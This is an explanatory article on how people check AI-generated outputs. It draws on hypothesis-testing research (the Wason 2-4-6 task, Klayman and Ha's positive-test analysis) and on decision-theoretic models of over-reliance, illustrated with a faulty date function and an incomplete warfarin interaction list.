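# How people check AI outputs: seeking confirming or refuting evidence, and over-reliance on capable systems

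## What it means to check an AI output

Checking an AI output means examining an answer, code or a recommendation to find out whether it is right. Programmers do this when they review code that a language model has written, and doctors do it when they read a model's summary of a patient's medicines. A reviewer can look for signs that the output is right or for signs that it is wrong, and the two searches often turn up different things. Psychologists have studied the choice between them since 1960, when Peter Wason published a laboratory task on how people test their own guesses. Researchers in aviation and process control have studied the related question of how closely operators watch a machine that is usually right.

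People now review much of the work that AI does. Google's chief executive, Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that AI generates 75% of all new code at the company, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million single actions, such as running a piece of code, that AI systems took through the company's public interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, according to an estimate Anthropic made using its own model.

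Neither figure measures how carefully those people looked. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They write that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to review and double-check, but that users have almost no means of doing so.

### Two outputs with a mistake in them

Call whatever is under review the *proposal*: the answer, rule, code or recommendation, whether a person or an AI made it.

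Suppose someone asks an AI for a function that counts the days between two dates. The request includes one example, in which the count from 1 March 2027 to 31 March 2027 is 30. The AI's function works for most dates, but it treats every February as having 28 days, so its count is a day short whenever the period includes a 29 February. Two colleagues review it. Ruth runs the example from the request, gets 30 and approves the code. Daniel remembers that leap years cause errors in date calculations, so he tries 28 February to 1 March 2028. The function returns 1, but the right answer is 2 because 2028 is a leap year.

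The other proposal is a list. A patient takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and five other medicines, and a doctor asks an AI which of the five interact with it. The AI lists aspirin and amiodarone, a heart drug. Both entries are correct, but the list omits fluconazole, an antifungal the patient also takes, which strengthens the effect of warfarin.

These are different kinds of error. The function gives a false answer, which anyone can see by running it on the right dates. The list is incomplete, though every entry in it is true. A doctor could confirm each entry in a reference book and still have a list that could harm the patient. To find the gap, she has to look outside the list, in this case at the other three medicines. That is easy with five medicines but much harder with an open-ended request, such as one for all the security holes in a program, because nobody has a short list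 of remaining candidates to check.

Anyone who reviews a proposal has to decide whether to check it, what to check, and what to conclude from the result. A reviewer can get any one of these decisions wrong even if the other two are right.

### Whether to check

Checking takes time that is sometimes better spent on other things. If Ruth wants the function for a birthday countdown, a missing day does little harm. If a bank will use it to charge interest, the same error affects every customer whose loan runs across a 29 February. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than the task requires, so a researcher can't demonstrate it just by showing that people checked little. The researcher also needs a standard for how much checking the task required.

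*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The doctor shows it if she would normally look up all five medicines in a reference book but reads the AI's list instead. This can lead to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a clerk bills a customer for one day instead of two because the function returned 1. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when the doctor leaves the warfarin dose unchanged because the list did not include fluconazole. Although the AI made a mistake by leaving fluconazole out, the doctor can still avoid her own omission error by finding what the list missed.

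The source of a proposal can also affect the decision. Ruth may check less because she thinks, perhaps rightly, that the AI is better at date arithmetic than she is. A separate influence is *competence threat*, the feeling that a comparison with someone else may show one to be less able. Ruth might feel it if her manager planned to compare the bugs she found with those a colleague found. It could change what she tests even if her opinion of the function stayed the same.

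### What to check

Research on this decision uses confusing terms, which Klayman and Ha (1987) did much to clarify in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They defined a *positive test* as checking a case that should have a given property if the hypothesis is true, and a *negative test* as checking one that should lack it. For the drug list, the property is "interacts with warfarin", so looking up aspirin is a positive test and looking up fluconazole is a negative one. Every medicine on the list does interact with warfarin, so only negative tests can reveal what the list is missing.

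The function is the opposite case. The AI claims that it returns the right count for any two dates, so every pair of dates is a positive test, and Ruth and Daniel each ran one. A negative test is possible only if the claim has limits. If the AI had added that the function gives wrong counts before 1900, trying two dates in 1850 would be a negative test. In Klayman and Ha's terms, the list is too narrow and the claim about the function is too broad. Which kind of test can expose the error depends on which of these problems the reviewer is facing, and the reviewer usually can't know that.

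A *confirmatory test* is one whose result the tester expects to agree with the proposal. Ruth's test was confirmatory because she expected 30. A *disconfirmatory test* is one that the tester chooses because its result may show the proposal wrong, and Daniel chose his dates for that reason. The definitions depend on what the tester expects, so nobody can classify a test from the dates alone. If Daniel had been sure that the function handled leap years and had run the same dates to impress a client, his test would have been confirmatory, even though the function would still have failed.

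Part of the literature uses these words differently. Wason described his participants as seeking confirmation because they mostly proposed cases that fitted their guess, and some studies likewise count every positive test as confirmatory and every negative test as disconfirmatory. By that definition Daniel's test was confirmatory, even though it found the bug. Klayman and Ha objected that "seeking disconfirmation" had come to mean both examining cases that should lack the property and examining the cases most likely to prove one wrong. These two activities coincided in Wason's task, but in general they do not.

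A *diagnostic test* has a result that is likely to differ depending on whether the proposal is right or wrong. Ruth's test was not diagnostic for the fault in this function, because a correct function and the faulty one both return 30. Choosing dates in a leap year would not necessarily have exposed the fault. For example, the function is also right for 1 to 31 March 2028, because that period does not include 29 February.

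In experiments on judging personality that Klayman and Ha discuss, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers, so the interviewer learns little. The problem is the question, not the use of positive tests. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test when put to a supposed introvert, but the person can answer no. A code reviewer who checks only that a function runs and returns a plausible number learns little for the same reason, since correct and incorrect functions can both pass. One can calculate how informative a test is from the probability of each result if the proposal is right and if it is wrong.

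### What to conclude from the result

A failed test can be stronger evidence than a passed one. Ruth's 30 fits a correct function but also many faulty ones, and Klayman and Ha call such a result ambiguous. Daniel's 1 proves that the function is wrong, provided he is right that the answer should be 2. Outside the laboratory, the expected answer may itself be wrong. Daniel may have miscounted, or the doctor's reference book may be out of date, and then a failed test is only evidence against the proposal, to weigh with the rest. A reviewer who trusts the AI's arithmetic more than his own could see the 1, decide the mistake must be his, and approve the faulty function even though he chose a good test.

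*Over-reliance* is accepting a system's output when checking or rejecting it would have given a better expected result. Ruth over-relied if the code was going to a bank, because date functions often fail in leap years and one more test would have taken her a minute. Agreeing with a correct output is not in itself evidence of over-reliance. But someone who skips a check that the stakes called for has taken a bad risk, even if the function they approve is correct.

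An acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well someone checks AI outputs. Suppose Ruth accepts 95 of 100 AI-written functions. If the five she rejected were the only bad ones, she reviewed them perfectly. If only 80 of the 100 were correct, she accepted at least 15 bad ones.

Asking people how much they trust a system is also not enough to tell whether they rely on it appropriately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. They reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance and found no agreed way of scoring it. Ten experiments used the traditional definition, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Ten others also considered the participant's answer before seeing the advice. *Evaluating the Influences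 of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows how the two approaches classify the same behaviour. In every row below, the person ends up with the AI's answer.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Traditional view | View that includes the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not classified |
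| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not classified |

An acceptance rate adds all four rows together. The traditional view separates correct advice from incorrect advice, but it still counts the last row as over-reliance, even though the person had the wrong answer before the AI gave any advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find a deeper fault in scoring people answer by answer. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, it looks as though the person follows the AI too little. Yet when researchers apply the traditional view to such experiments, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much. Guo and colleagues therefore define a person's reliance level as a probability:

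γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The person over-relies when γ is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker who has the same information and makes the choices with the best expected payoff.

Suppose Ruth and an AI answer yes-or-no questions and disagree on 100 of them, and the AI is right on 80 of those. If nothing in the questions helps her tell which 80, her best policy is to take the AI's answer every time. She will accept 20 wrong answers, and the traditional view will count each as over-reliance, although no other policy would do better on average. Now suppose a careful reader could spot all of the AI's mistakes. Ruth should then accept the 80 right answers and reject the 20 wrong ones. If she instead picks 80 to accept at random, she can expect 68 right answers instead of 100, even though she relies on the AI as often as she should.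 Guo and colleagues call this a discrimination loss, meaning a failure to tell good advice from bad, and distinguish it from the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom. Their model lets the decision-maker choose only between her own answer and the AI's. A code reviewer can also run another test, and failing to run a worthwhile one should also count as over-reliance.

### What each kind of evidence measures

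How much people check, which tests they pick and which errors they accept are three different things. Ruth could run the function on March in twenty different years, do twenty times as much checking as Daniel, and still approve the same faulty code.

Researchers can use formal analysis, without participants, to work out which tests could expose an error under stated assumptions. This gives a standard for judging whether someone chose a good test. In rule-discovery tasks, people try to find a hidden rule by proposing cases, and experimenters measure which cases they choose to test. In social-influence experiments, researchers vary who a proposal comes from and record whether people test it differently or simply adopt it. In automation simulators, researchers record how often operators look at the information behind automated advice and how many of its failures they miss. Of these methods,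 this comes closest to measuring how much people check.

Most experiments with AI advice include some wrong advice and record people's final answers. This measures how often people accept errors, but often doesn't show whether they checked the advice at all. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 20 had people decide in more than one step, typically giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. A reviewer at work, by contrast, usually starts from the finished output. Trials of remedies compare people who receive some help or instruction with people who don't, and an increase in checking doesn't by itself show that fewer errors get through.

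Records of real use cover approvals, interruptions and time spent, but usually no one knows which outputs were correct. In Anthropic's records of its coding tool, Claude Code, new users let the tool act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the tool). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The records fit that interpretation, but they do not show how many mistakes either group let through.

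## Formal analysis of which tests can expose an error

A reviewer who tests the wrong cases can miss an error no matter how many tests she runs. Klayman and Ha worked out which cases can expose errors in hypotheses generally. In one of their examples, an astrophysicist has a theory about which stars have planets. The stars the theory covers are the proposed set, and the stars that actually have planets are the true set. A proposal under review also has a proposed set, the cases it covers, and a true set, the cases that have the property in question. It is correct only if the two sets are identical. A *false positive* is a case in only the proposed set, and a *false negative* is a case in only the true set.

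Positive tests check cases inside the proposed set, so they can find only false positives, while negative tests check cases outside it and can find only false negatives. Klayman and Ha distinguish five ways the two sets can relate and illustrate three with a manufacturer that believes television commercials are the way to advertise its products. The last two rows below extend their example.

| How the sets are related | What really works | Can a positive test refute the belief? | Can a negative test refute it? |
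|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed set lies inside the true set | Any visual advertising | No | Yes |
| The sets overlap | Humorous advertising | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed set surrounds the true set | Prime-time television only | Yes | No |
| The sets have nothing in common | Radio only | Yes, every time | Yes |
| The sets are identical | Television only | No | No |

In the last row, where the belief is correct, passing tests prove the belief only if the number of cases is finite and someone checks them all.

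Klayman and Ha did not write about AI outputs, but the doctor's drug list fits the first row of their scheme, and the claim that Ruth's date function handles every pair of dates fits the third. The doctor can settle her question by looking up all five medicines. Ruth can't try every pair of dates, so passing tests will never prove that her function is correct.

### When positive tests find more errors

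People tend to test cases where they expect the property to be present or already know it is. Klayman and Ha call this the *positive test strategy*. Wason designed his task to make this strategy fail by choosing a rule much broader than the guess most people make. Klayman and Ha asked how well the strategy works on problems that were not designed to defeat it.

Their answer uses four quantities. The proportion of all cases that truly have the property is p(t), and the proportion that the proposal covers is p(h). The chance that a positive test refutes the proposal is z⁺, the share of covered cases that lack the property. The chance that a negative test refutes it is z⁻, the share of uncovered cases that have the property. They are related as follows:

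z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If the proposal is about the right size, so that p(h) equals p(t), this becomes:

z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p(t))/p(t)

Positive tests are then more likely to find an error whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property.

Checking the items an AI tool flags can be far more likely to expose its mistakes than checking the items it doesn't flag. Suppose a program contains 10,000 functions, 100 of which have a security hole, and an AI tool flags 100 functions, 40 of which are harmless. The tool has found 60 holes and missed 40, which are among the 9,900 functions it did not flag. Someone who examines a random flagged function has a 40% chance of finding a mistake by the tool, compared with about 0.4% for a random unflagged function.

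This depends on the tool flagging roughly the right number of functions. If 100 functions have holes and the tool flags only 60 of them, positive tests will never find a mistake, although the tool has missed 40. Klayman and Ha thought it reasonable to assume that a hypothesis is about the right size, because people have little confidence in one that they believe predicts far too many or too few cases. A reviewer who receives a list from an AI has less reason to assume this. But if she knows that similar programs usually have about 100 holes, she should look for omissions in a list of 60.

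To find omissions, it is better to start from cases already known to have the property and check whether the proposal covers them than to search the unflagged functions. The tool missed 40 of the 100 real holes, so a hole picked at random from those 100 has a 40% chance of exposing an omission. A reviewer could use holes that users have already reported, though these may be easier to find than the rest. The doctor could take a reference table of drugs that interact with warfarin, pick out the ones her patient takes, and check whether the AI listed them. Klayman and Ha also count this as part of the positive test strategy, because it starts from cases where the property is present.

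The choice of test depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as well as how likely the test is to find one. Klayman and Ha contrast a personnel director, who may worry most about hiring someone incompetent, with doctors dealing with a serious infectious disease, for whom missing a case is worse than treating someone unnecessarily. The warfarin list is more like the infectious disease case, because omitting a drug can cause a dangerous bleed, while listing one by mistake wastes a few minutes.

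Sometimes a reviewer can run only positive tests. A university can see how the students it admitted turn out, but it learns little about the ones it rejected. Klayman and Ha point out that the university may then keep narrowing its criteria, because it sees its false positives but never its false negatives. A company that uses an AI to screen job applicants would have the same problem.

Their analysis covers one hypothesis at a time. *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) extends it to a person trying to find the true rule among many. If there are 100 equally plausible rules and only one of them predicts "yes" for a given case, the answer will probably be "no" and eliminate just that one. A case for which 50 rules predict "yes" will eliminate 50 whatever the answer. So the best test divides the remaining rules in half.

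People can rarely think of all 100 rules, and most rules cover only a minority of cases, so a case picked at random usually fits fewer than half of them. A case that fits the rule the person has in mind tends to fit closer to half. Navarro and Perfors found that positive tests are therefore close to optimal when rules cover, on average, less than half of the possible cases. Once a person can consider all the remaining rules, positive tests lose this advantage, and it is better to look directly for a case that splits the rules evenly. Daniel was closer to this situation, because he had a particular fault in mind and could choose dates on which a correct function and a faulty one would give different answers.

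### How much a passed test should reassure

A test that can expose an error may still miss it. If Ruth counted the days from 28 February to 1 March in a year picked at random, the faulty function would pass about three times in four, because only about one year in four is a leap year. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an output is wrong after it has passed a test:

P(wrong | pass) = P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong) / [P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong) + P(right) × P(pass | right)]

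Suppose an AI writes 1,000 functions, of which 10% are wrong, and the correct ones pass every test. With a weak test, such as glancing over the code to see if it looks sensible, 90% of the wrong functions also pass. That leaves 900 correct functions and 90 wrong ones, so a function that passes still has a 9.1% chance of being wrong, down from 10%. If the test is stronger, such as running the code on dates that often cause trouble, only 30% of the wrong functions pass. There are then 30 wrong functions among the 930 that pass, which lowers the chance of error to 3.2%.

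The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a function is wrong start at 1 to 9. A pass on the weak test multiplies them by 0.9, and a pass on the strong test multiplies them by 0.3. Each multiplier is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the function is wrong divided by its probability if the function is right. A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence either way. The reviewer would need twelve passes on weak tests to be as reassured as she would be by one pass on the strong test, and each would have to provide new evidence, which running the function on March dates twelve times would not do.

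A test's likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. If only 1% of the functions an AI writes are wrong, a pass on the weak test lowers the chance of error to about 0.9%, and a pass on the strong test lowers it to about 0.3%. Someone who only glances over this AI's code can therefore be 99.1% sure it is correct, while someone who runs the strong test on the less accurate AI's code can be only 96.8% sure. But the first person was already 99% sure before she looked, so she would be wrong to attribute her confidence to the check.

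A failed test changes the tester's belief much more than a passed test, but it happens less often. Klayman and Ha showed that the two results contribute equally to the expected size of the change. With the strong test and a 10% chance of error, there is a 93% chance of a pass, which lowers the chance of error by 6.8 percentage points, and a 7% chance of a failure, which raises it by 90 points. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 6.3 points in both cases.

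So far every failure has been a real error. Suppose instead that 5% of correct functions also fail the strong test because its expected answer is wrong. Then 1,000 functions from the less accurate AI will produce 70 real failures and 45 false alarms, while 1,000 from the more accurate AI will produce 7 real failures and about 50 false alarms. A reviewer who trusts the more accurate AI is therefore right to suspect the test first when one of its functions fails. This justifies rechecking the expected answer but not ignoring the failure, since about one in eight failures is still a real error.

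### When a check is worth its cost

A test saves something only when the output is wrong and the test catches the error. Its expected saving is therefore:

expected saving = chance of error × chance that the test catches it × harm if the error gets through

The weak test catches 10% of wrong outputs and the strong test catches 70%. The units of harm in the table are arbitrary, but the burden of checking has to be in the same units.

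| Chance of error | Test | Saving if harm is 100 | Saving if harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Weak | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | Strong | 7 | 70 |
| 1% | Weak | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1% | Strong | 0.7 | 7 |

Suppose each test costs 2. When the harm is 100, only the strong test is worth running, and only on the less accurate AI. When the harm is 1,000, the strong test is worth running on both AIs, and the weak test only on the less accurate one.

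Trust in a competent source can therefore be a good reason to check less. When the chance of error is 1% and the harm is 100, a reviewer who skips the strong test saves 2 and gives up 0.7 in expected harm prevented, so this is not over-reliance. If the harm is 1,000, skipping the test is over-reliance, because the reviewer gives up 7 to save 2. But competence does not make a weak test informative. In every pair of rows, the strong test prevents seven times as much expected harm as the weak one. If an AI is good enough that the strong test isn't worth running, a weak test that takes as much effort is worth even less, and a reviewer who runs it instead does the same work for very little of the benefit.

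In practice, stronger tests usually take more resources, so a reviewer may want to use a weaker test to decide when to run a stronger one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a rule for this. The reviewer accepts the output if it scores high enough on the weaker test, rejects it if it scores low enough, and runs the stronger test if the score is in between. This works only if the weaker test gives different scores to right and wrong outputs. In the model in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), verification is never strictly the best choice once it takes more than a certain amount of resources, and readers just decide whether to trust the AI's answer or ignore it.

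The person who checks an AI's output may not be the person who suffers from an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Their formula for the benefit of checking also multiplies the chance of an AI error by the chance of detecting it and the value of correcting it, then subtracts the effort of checking. A worker who finds an error then has to redo the task, which takes more effort and may not succeed. The worker weighs her own gains and losses, while her employer may have much more at stake.

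Suppose the chance of error is 1%, and an error would cost Ruth 100 and her bank 1,000. Using the numbers in the table, the strong test is worth 0.7 to her and 7 to the bank. If the test costs her 2, she skips it, although the bank would want her to run it. She has made no mistake in reasoning and has no bias towards the machine. Huang and colleagues show that access to AI can in this way make a fully rational worker's output less valuable to the institution. They also find that a small difference in a worker's ability to detect errors can lead her to switch abruptly from checking the AI's work to accepting it unchecked.

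Reviewers can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that the chance of having missed an error falls exponentially with the time spent looking for it. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts are wrong. By his formula, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are wrong and less than a minute if 1% are wrong. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished drafts will contain an error. A more accurate AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate unless the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%.

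This exact result depends on the assumed detection curve, and the proportion of errors that get through changes when Lijo tries other curves. But he finds that, whatever the curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never spends longer checking, and never lets fewer errors through, than one who estimates it correctly. In the example, if 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes that only 1% are, she finishes each one about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. If she overestimated the error rate by a factor of ten, she would lose only 7 minutes. Trusting an AI too little is therefore safer than trusting it too much, at least when errors take this long to deal with.

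### How a claim changes trust in its source

All these calculations start from the reviewer's estimate of how often the source is wrong, which she may base partly on what the source tells her. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two Bayesian models in which a person who hears a claim revises her belief in both the claim and the source.

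In the model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a source is reliable, and it tells her something she already thought 90% likely. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the source rises to 88%. If she had thought the claim only 10% likely, her confidence in the source would fall to 44%, while her belief in the claim would rise to 50%. In this model, a report raises her confidence in the source if she already thought the claim more likely than not, and lowers it if she thought the claim unlikely.

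Olsson and Angere's model also allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. A listener should believe a claim less after hearing it from such a source, as a buyer might when a used-car dealer says one car is better than another.

Collins and colleagues tested both models with short scenarios. In one, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Among 99 people, reliable sources raised belief in the claims by about 1.8 points on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and unreliable ones lowered it by about 0.7. The drop fits Olsson and Angere's model better, since a coin-flipper's claim should have no effect. A repeat of the study with 79 people showed the same pattern.

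Other participants rated the sources. Expected claims raised the perceived reliability of the source by about half a point, both in a study of 131 people and in a repeat with 79. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the larger study, but the repeat was inconclusive. In a further experiment, 416 people rated how convincing a neutral claim was, some of them after the same source had made an expected or unexpected claim. Ratings were about 0.6 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. The experiment couldn't show whether the expected claim had helped the source's credibility, the unexpected one had harmed it, or both.

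The sources in these experiments were people, participants couldn't check anything before rating them, and expected claims had only a small effect on rated reliability. The mechanism still matters for reviewing AI outputs because it depends on how plausible a claim seems, not on whether it is true. A wrong answer that looks right will raise a reviewer's trust in the AI, so she will think errors are less likely and see less value in checking the next answer. This is reasonable if she has independent grounds for finding the answer plausible. But if it seems plausible because of the same AI's earlier answers, she is treating the AI's agreement with itself as evidence that it is reliable.

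### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes that a test is equally likely to catch every error, but the source and the checker may make the same mistakes. If Ruth asked the AI that wrote her function to write the tests as well, it might again treat every February as having 28 days, and the faulty function would pass. Suppose that half of the AI's errors come from misunderstandings that it repeats when writing the tests. The strong test would then catch 35% of wrong outputs instead of 70%. With a 10% prior chance of error, an output that passed would have a 6.7% chance of being wrong, instead of 3.2%.

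*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a verifier that can overrule a majority vote of AI workers, and whose error rate may rise when the workers share a failure. The verifier is wrong 2% of the time in ordinary cases, and its error rate during a shared failure is set at 2%, 50% or 100%. Someone who tested the verifier only on ordinary cases would measure 2% and could not tell which of the three rates applied during a shared failure. *AI-Augmented Research* points out that human readers who rely on the same AI summary also get the same error, so a second opinion from one of them adds very little.

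A reviewer also rarely knows the chance of error. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) assumes known error rates in its calculations but notes that in practice people have to estimate them from cases that have both an AI output and a verified answer. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A reviewer who stops checking because the AI seems reliable also stops collecting the evidence that would show whether she is wrong.

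Finally, the formula holds only if the reviewer recognises an error when the test reveals one. Klayman and Ha mention an astrophysicist who has to decide whether a blur in a picture is a planet. Someone checking the drug list might look up fluconazole and read that it inhibits the enzyme CYP2C9. Unless he knows that this enzyme breaks down warfarin, he will move on to the next medicine. If a reviewer recognises only half of the errors that a test reveals, the test's expected saving is halved. With a 10% chance of error and a harm of 100, the strong test's saving falls from 7 to 3.5, which is still more than its cost of 2. A reviewer who recognises only a quarter of them would save 1.75, which is less than the cost, and would do better to pass the check to someone who can interpret the result.

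## Rule-discovery experiments on testing one's own and other people's proposals

Many researchers have used a number puzzle called the 2-4-6 task to find out which tests people choose. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave it to 29 psychology students individually.

The experimenter told the student that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule about how three numbers relate to each other. The student then wrote down three numbers and a reason for choosing them, and the experimenter said whether the numbers fitted the rule. Students could try as many triples as they liked, but had to feel highly confident before announcing a rule. If the rule was wrong, the experimenter said so, and the student carried on until they found the right one, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

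The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, which all fitted, and announced that each number is two more than the last. Told that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. She made two more wrong announcements, both about equal gaps between the numbers, before she tried 1-4-9 and got the rule right in her fifth announcement.

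A 25-year-old who got the rule right the first time began with similar triples but then varied them more. She reversed the order with 6-4-2, which did not fit the rule, made the gaps unequal with 2-6-8, and switched to odd numbers with 1-17-23.

Only six of the 29 students (21%) announced the right rule on their first attempt. Another 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced anything. Those who were wrong had tried an average of 3.7 triples before their first announcement, compared with 8 for those who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any triples that conflicted with the ideas they had written down. Engineers, scientists and statisticians also tend to announce wrong rules with confidence, according to the research that Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt review in *When Falsification Fails*.

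Most of the wrong guesses were too narrow, like the AI's drug list, so positive tests could never refute them.

### Classifying a test by what the tester expects

Wason counted a triple as confirming if it agreed with the student's stated reasons. In 1962 the psychologist Wetherick objected that this ignores the answer the student expects. A student who thinks the rule is "even numbers ascending in twos" might try 24-26-28 because they suspect large numbers won't fit. Wason would count this triple as confirming, even though the student is looking for a "no".

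Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, use the four-way classification that came out of this objection. They call a test disconfirmatory only if the tester predicts an answer that would contradict the guess. The examples below are theirs, for the guess "even numbers ascending in twos". The last two columns follow from Wason's rule.

| Kind of test | Triple | Does it fit the guess? | Expected answer | Actual answer | Does the answer refute the guess? |
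|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory positive | 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confirmatory negative | 23-25-27 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disconfirmatory positive | 24-26-28 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Disconfirmatory negative | 5-10-15 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test can refute the guess whatever the tester expects, as with Daniel's leap-year dates. The tester's expectation shows whether they were trying to prove the guess wrong or assumed it would pass the test.

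Poletiek (1996), in *Paradoxes of falsification*, used this distinction to study how people test their own best guess when told to refute it. Cowley and Byrne report the results. When people were told simply to test the guess, 86% of their tests were confirmatory positive and none were disconfirmatory negative. The figures were similar, 80% and 3%, when they were told to confirm it. When they were told to get the guess rejected, they still expected most of their tests to agree with it; 54% of all tests were negative tests of this kind and 32% were positive ones.

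In Poletiek's experiment, instructing people to try to falsify their guess changed the tests they ran. At least 54% of the tests were negative, compared with at most 14% under the neutral instruction, and only negative tests can refute a guess that is too narrow. Poletiek concluded that people cannot make sense of trying to falsify a guess, but these people were testing their best guess, and anyone who believes a guess is right will expect tests to agree with it. For a reviewer trying to find errors, the choice of tests matters more than the results the reviewer expects.

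The experiment also gave people little opportunity to use negative tests. Cowley-Cunningham (2015), in *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, points out that the 94 participants produced only three triples each and that Poletiek analysed only the first. In Klayman and Ha's later work, negative tests tended to appear only after the first three triples. People also seem able to use negative tests when they have a reason to. According to *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task*, they readily produce triples that don't fit, and understand what the answers imply, if doing so helps them reach a goal.

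### Testing someone else's guess

Cowley and Byrne wanted to know whether people would try harder to refute a guess that was not their own. They asked 64 people to choose triples that would help Peter, an imaginary participant in the 2-4-6 task, discover whether his guess was right. For half of them, Peter's guess was "even numbers ascending in twos", which is wrong, and for the other half it was "any ascending numbers", which is right. Half of each group also knew the true rule. For each triple, people recorded whether they expected it to fit Peter's guess and whether they expected it to fit the true rule.

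In a second experiment, 32 other people tested the wrong guess without knowing the true rule. Half read that the guess was Peter's, and half read that it was their own. The table gives the percentage of each kind of test in both experiments.

| Whose guess, and what the tester knew | Confirmatory positive | Confirmatory negative | Disconfirmatory positive | Disconfirmatory negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
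| Experiment 1: Peter's wrong guess, true rule known | 6 | 4 | 0 | 90 |
| Experiment 1: Peter's wrong guess, true rule unknown | 61 | 9 | 8 | 22 |
| Experiment 1: Peter's right guess, true rule known | 86 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiment 1: Peter's right guess, true rule unknown | 72 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Experiment 2: Peter's wrong guess, true rule unknown | 46 | 14 | 8 | 32 |
| Experiment 2: own wrong guess, true rule unknown | 67 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

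The 90% in the first row shows that people can construct a counterexample when they know that one exists. All 16 people in that group produced at least one. But they already knew the true rule, so they only needed a triple that fitted it but not Peter's guess. Ruth would be in this position only if she already knew that the date function ignored leap years and wanted to prove it to a colleague.

People who did not know the true rule behaved very differently. Only 22% of their tests of Peter's wrong guess were disconfirmatory negative tests, and 70% were confirmatory. They too were checking someone else's guess and had been told to help him find out whether it was right, but they mostly ran tests they expected it to pass.

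In the second experiment, 32% of the tests of Peter's guess were disconfirmatory negative, compared with 7% of the tests of people's own guess, but this difference was not statistically reliable. The 32% figure is also uncertain because the same condition gave 22% in the first experiment, with another group of 16 people.

People's final decisions differed more clearly. Ten of the 16 people who tested Peter's guess (62%) abandoned it, compared with four of the 16 who tested their own (25%). Cowley and Byrne report a p-value of 0.016, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. Counting both directions gives about 0.03. If one fewer person had abandoned Peter's guess and one more had abandoned their own, the difference would not have been statistically significant by either measure.

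It isn't clear why people abandoned Peter's guess more often. They may have had more evidence against it, because 46% of their tests were negative, compared with 24% for people testing their own guess. They may also have taken the same evidence more seriously when it counted against Peter's guess.

Cowley and Byrne assigned participants their "own" guess, so the participants had put no work into it. People might defend a guess more strongly if they had thought of it themselves, in which case the experiment understates the effect. But someone who reads "your hypothesis is even numbers ascending in twos" may take it as an instruction to hold that view, which would exaggerate the effect.

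### Having less to do, or being less attached

Reviewing a finished proposal is easier than coming up with one. This could make people seem better at criticizing other people's proposals than their own, even if they did not care whose proposal it was.

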